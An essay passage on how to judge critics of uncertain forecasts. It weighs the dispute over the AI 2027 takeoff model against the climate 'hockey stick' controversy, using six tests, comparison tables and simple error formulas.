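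thezvi kept these questions apart when reviewing titotal's critique. The review lists titotal's other blog posts, many of which attack optimistic claims about AI or the communities that make them, and hints that titotal may have an axe to grind. It still calls the substance of the critique excellent and accepts several of its points.

A true claim can mislead if someone has selected it for a purpose. Readers could have checked every paper the tobacco industry funded on heredity and stress without learning much about cigarettes. Knowing who paid for a set of claims is therefore a good reason to look for what they leave out.

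### When there is no settled finding

Biddle and Leuschner define dissent as objecting to a conclusion, especially a widely held one. Miller gives three signs that agreement among scientists reflects knowledge: they share basic assumptions and use terms the same way, their evidence comes from several methods, and they have different backgrounds and interests. Forecasts of AI takeoff don't clearly show any of these signs. The forecasters have changed their main milestone twice and depend on a few related measurements, and many of them know one another.

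The finding that AI has improved rapidly is much better supported. Different tests show it, and both critics like titotal and the people they criticise accept it.

Biddle and Leuschner's conditions also work differently for a forecast:

- The consequences of wrongly dismissing a dangerous takeoff could be severe, but wrongly accepting the forecast has costs too, such as abandoned careers or a reckless race with China.
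- Forecasters have few established standards to break. They have no agreed rule about when to run a backcast or how many adjustable numbers a model may have.
- AI companies have interests on both sides, so it isn't clear which mistake would favour producers. Miller observes that this depends on whether the producers make the problem or the solution, and AI companies say they make both.
- The costs of unnecessary regulation would fall mostly on companies and their customers, while everyone would suffer from a catastrophe. This condition carries over best.

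If the test relied only on severe consequences, critics of more frightening forecasts would be easier to call harmful, so a forecaster could gain protection from criticism by predicting something worse. Biddle and Leuschner avoid this by also requiring that the critics have broken standards. They also say they are not discussing scientists who merely doubt the validity or usefulness of climate models.

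Miller's discussion of Copernicus suggests that both sides of a dispute can lack knowledge, even when one of them is right. Copernicus was right that the Earth goes round the sun, but he could not explain why the stars showed no apparent shift as the Earth moved. The consensus against him did not rest on knowledge either, because the Church had blocked research into alternatives. The same could be true of people who confidently predict an AI takeoff and people who confidently rule one out.

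### Six things to check

Without a settled finding, we can still examine how critics work and what they infer. The following questions don't require anyone to read a critic's mind:

1. Can other people inspect the data, code and reasoning?
2. Does the critic apply the same standard to rival claims?
3. Does the critic withdraw points that others have refuted?
4. How far does the error move the conclusion?
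5. Does the critic infer that there is no risk because a model is bad?
6. Who paid the critics, and who chose them?

Openness is the easiest test to apply, but people can abuse demands for it. In 2005 Congressman Joe Barton sent the climate scientist Michael Mann a letter demanding his computer code, his funding sources and a detailed account of his work for the IPCC. Biddle and Leuschner report that Barton implied he had the power to compel an answer when he did not, and that Mann had to get legal advice. Nosek (2025), in *Science becomes trustworthy by constantly questioning itself*, warns more generally that politicians can exploit science's self-criticism. It is reasonable to ask for the code behind a published result, but a demand for years of paperwork may be a way to stop someone working.

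Philosophers have debated whether critics should have to withdraw refuted points. *Critical Contextual Empiricism for Busy People* explains Helen Longino's view that scientific communities must respond to criticism, and that critics must change their criticism when they receive a compelling answer. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, argue that this does not work as a criterion for appropriate dissent. The test is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which answers are compelling, and a stubborn critic is sometimes right. It works best for narrow factual matters, such as whether a number appears in a table.

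On the size of errors, thezvi proposes that modellers should have to justify a choice only if it affects the outcome. This is a sensible rule for readers, but nobody knows whether a choice affects the outcome until someone has varied it, which Johnson wanted the forecasters to do.

A risk can be real even if the model used to estimate it is bad. Suppose a model gives a 55% chance of some event, other evidence suggests 20%, and a reader weights the two equally. The combined estimate is 37.5%. If the model turns out to be worthless, the estimate should fall to 20%, which may still be high enough to act on.

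### The hockey stick

The dispute over the "hockey stick" is a useful borderline case because the critics were partly right. Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the graph in 1998 and extended it in 1999. It shows estimated temperatures in the northern hemisphere over the past thousand years, which stay nearly level for a long stretch and then rise steeply in the twentieth century. The estimates come from tree rings, ice cores and other natural records rather than from a climate model simulation.

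Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in the mining industry, and the economist Ross McKitrick attacked the temperature reconstruction by Michael Mann's team in 2003. Biddle and Leuschner say the pair used an incorrect version of the data. In 2005 McIntyre and McKitrick made a better objection, to how Mann's team had combined the tree-ring records. The team used principal component analysis, which reduces a large set of records to a few shared patterns, starting with the one that accounts for the most variation.

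Analysts normally measure variation from each record's average over the whole period, but Mann's team used the twentieth-century average. If a record has a standard deviation σ around its long-term average, and its twentieth-century average differs from that by *m*, then

average squared distance from the twentieth-century mean = σ² + *m*²

A record with an unusual twentieth century therefore seems to vary more than it does. When *m* equals σ, its apparent variance doubles. The analysis gives more weight to records that appear to vary more, so it overweights such records. McIntyre and McKitrick showed that the method usually produced a hockey stick even from random data.

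With the normal average, the hockey-stick pattern in the North American tree rings dropped from first place to fourth. McIntyre and McKitrick kept only the first two patterns, and the hockey stick disappeared. Mann's team replied that the usual rule for how many patterns to keep gave five, and with all five the hockey stick reappeared.

Biddle and Leuschner think that throwing out the fourth pattern violated a basic standard, that discarded data should be checked to make sure they are noise. This seems right, but their account is one-sided. They write that a 2006 report by the US National Academy of Sciences vindicated Mann's team. The report supported the team's main result, with high confidence for the past 400 years and less before 1600, but it also advised against how the team had centred the data and against using some of the tree species that McIntyre and McKitrick had questioned. Each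 side had broken a convention, which supports de Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection to relying on standards.

A clearer test is whether the error was large enough to change the conclusion. In 2007 Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann recalculated the "hockey stick" temperature reconstruction and found that corrections raised early fifteenth-century temperatures by about 0.05 to 0.10 °C, which is small compared with the twentieth-century warming of about 0.6 °C. Other teams have since found a similar shape with different methods. The evidence that people are causing the warming didn't depend on the reconstruction.

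Politicians gave the criticism much more weight than this. Senator James Inhofe used the 2003 paper to oppose a bill to limit emissions. Barton commissioned a report from the statistician Edward Wegman, whose team endorsed McIntyre and McKitrick's conclusions and added an analysis of how closely climate scientists worked together. A journal later retracted a similar analysis by Wegman and others for plagiarism, but neither the plagiarism nor the political use of the criticism made its point about averages wrong.

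### The tests applied

The table applies the six questions to four sets of critics. It also applies them to the AI 2027 forecasters, since people can exaggerate certainty as well as doubt. For the forecasters, the fifth question becomes whether they treated a rough model as proof of danger.

| Test | titotal | Johnson | Climate Working Group | McIntyre and McKitrick | AI 2027 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
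| Open to inspection | Yes, shared code and a draft | Yes, argued in public from public code | Report public, meetings and records secret | Yes, published code in 2005 | Yes, but the write-up misdescribed parts of the code |
| Same standard for rivals | Partly, strict with AI 2027 but offered no rival forecast | Little evidence either way | No, left the IPCC's range out of the summary | Partly, fixed the average but kept too few patterns | Partly, counted results near an illustrative curve as support |
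| Withdraws refuted points | Yes, on the RE-Bench inputs | No clear case | No, dissolved without a correction | Mostly not, disputed the rebuttals | Yes, though a full reply took half a year |
| Effect of the error | Nine months from the bug | 18 months, with related changes | Little, the IPCC had already allowed for hot models | 0.05 to 0.10 °C in the early fifteenth century | 27 months from all corrections |
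| Bad model, so no risk | No | No | Partly, accepted warming but played down the danger | Not in the papers, though politicians did | Partly, stated wide uncertainty under a 2027 headline |
| Who paid or chose them | Chose the topic, later received $500 from the forecasters | Chose the topic, later received $500 from the forecasters | The energy secretary chose all five | Reported no outside funding, spoke at Marshall Institute events | Work for a nonprofit that relies on donations |

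Adding these answers up into a score would be misleading, because one serious failure can outweigh several good answers. For example, the Climate Working Group made its report public, but that doesn't make up for the report's selective summary, which matters more in advice to a government than it would on a personal blog.

titotal and Johnson do well because they made specific claims that others could check, and the forecasters changed their model as a result. titotal's weakest answer is on equal standards. thezvi argues that most claims about AI, including confident claims that it will progress slowly, would fall apart much faster under the same scrutiny. This doesn't answer any of titotal's objections, but readers should remember it before replacing AI 2027 with a forecast that nobody has examined.

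The forecasters' main failing was in how they presented their work. titotal complained that they described it as a forecast based on rigorous modelling, when many of the inputs were guesses. The date in the scenario's title added to the impression of rigour. We have no evidence that they meant to mislead anyone, but readers could have come away far more certain than the forecasters were.

### Whether a critic must offer a rival model

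Lifland defended his model as the "least bad" one available and was not sure which model titotal preferred. thezvi wrote that nobody had proposed a better attempt to forecast the future and take all of it seriously. titotal has written a scenario about mediocre AI, *Slopworld 2035*, but says it isn't a forecast.

A critic doesn't need a rival model to show that a model has a bug or that its curve becomes infinite. McIntyre and McKitrick's point about averages was correct even though they did not offer their own temperature history. If critics had to supply a replacement, they couldn't challenge bad models in any field where good ones are impossible.

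The demand is more reasonable when a critic says what people should believe or do. A reader who rejects one forecast still has some other expectation, even if it is only that next year will resemble this one. It is then fair to compare the model with a simple alternative, such as METR's steady doubling, and defenders of a complicated model should have to show what it adds. thezvi accepts that even the best available model must reach some minimum quality, but thinks AI 2027 did. titotal thinks it did not, and there is no agreed standard for deciding who is right.

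### Whether a flawed model beats intuition

titotal, a physicist, wants a model to have a strong conceptual basis or a good match with existing data before anyone makes decisions from it. thezvi replies that people can't postpone their decisions until such a model exists. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who has to assume something about the next few decades of AI even if they never write down a number.

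Whether a flawed model helps depends on how flawed it is and on where its errors come from. Suppose a forecaster's intuition is typically wrong by *a* years and a model by *b* years, with a correlation ρ between their errors and no consistent bias in either. The typical error of their average is

½ √(*a*² + *b*² + 2ρ*ab*)

The table shows the result for an intuition that is typically wrong by three years.

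| Model's typical error | Correlation with intuition | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 2.1 years |
| 3 years | 0.8 | 2.8 years |
| 6 years | 0 | 3.4 years |
| 6 years | 0.8 | 4.3 years |

Averaging a model's forecast with an intuitive one helps a good deal if the model is no worse than intuition and their errors are independent. It hardly helps if both rest on the same person's guesses, as they largely did in AI 2027. If the model is much worse, the average is worse than intuition alone, unless the forecaster knows to give the model less weight.

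So the forecasters' claim that modelling plus intuition beats intuition alone is not always true. But models also let other people find out which guesses matter. Nobody could have discovered that Lifland's date depended so heavily on one 10% figure if he had published only the date. thezvi would keep this advantage by using a simpler model with wider uncertainty, and would use the detailed estimates of future obstacles only to inform a forecaster's judgement.

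### Whether "bad" was a fair word

titotal put the word "bad" in the critique's title and repeated it near the beginning. thezvi objected that the title and tone did not match the quality of the analysis, and that readers could have learned of the disagreement without the insult. The forecasters conceded important limitations and some outright errors, but denied that these made the model bad.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the title of titotal's post, noting that many people read only the title and that titotal had already discussed the details with the forecasters in private. Nanda thought the post was meant to tell a wider audience that a prestigious model did not deserve its prestige, and that a gentler title would not have done that. thezvi replied that this was true only if the aim was to lower the model's status, and hoped for a better aim.

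Nanda has the better argument about this word. AI 2027 had reached millions of people through a video, which is why titotal examined it. Few of those people would have read a long technical post with a neutral title. But someone who sees only the title may conclude that the forecast is false, which titotal did not show.

Calling a model bad is much milder than calling a person a denier. *On allegations of invasive species denialism* (2019) discusses scientists who made that accusation in a dispute over introduced species. It warns that denial and criticism can be hard to tell apart, especially when the critics come from another discipline, and that false accusations can damage trust in science. titotal's title called the timeline model bad, but Tyler Cowen's headline about the same critique, "Modeling errors in AI doom circles", extended the faults of one model to a whole group of people.
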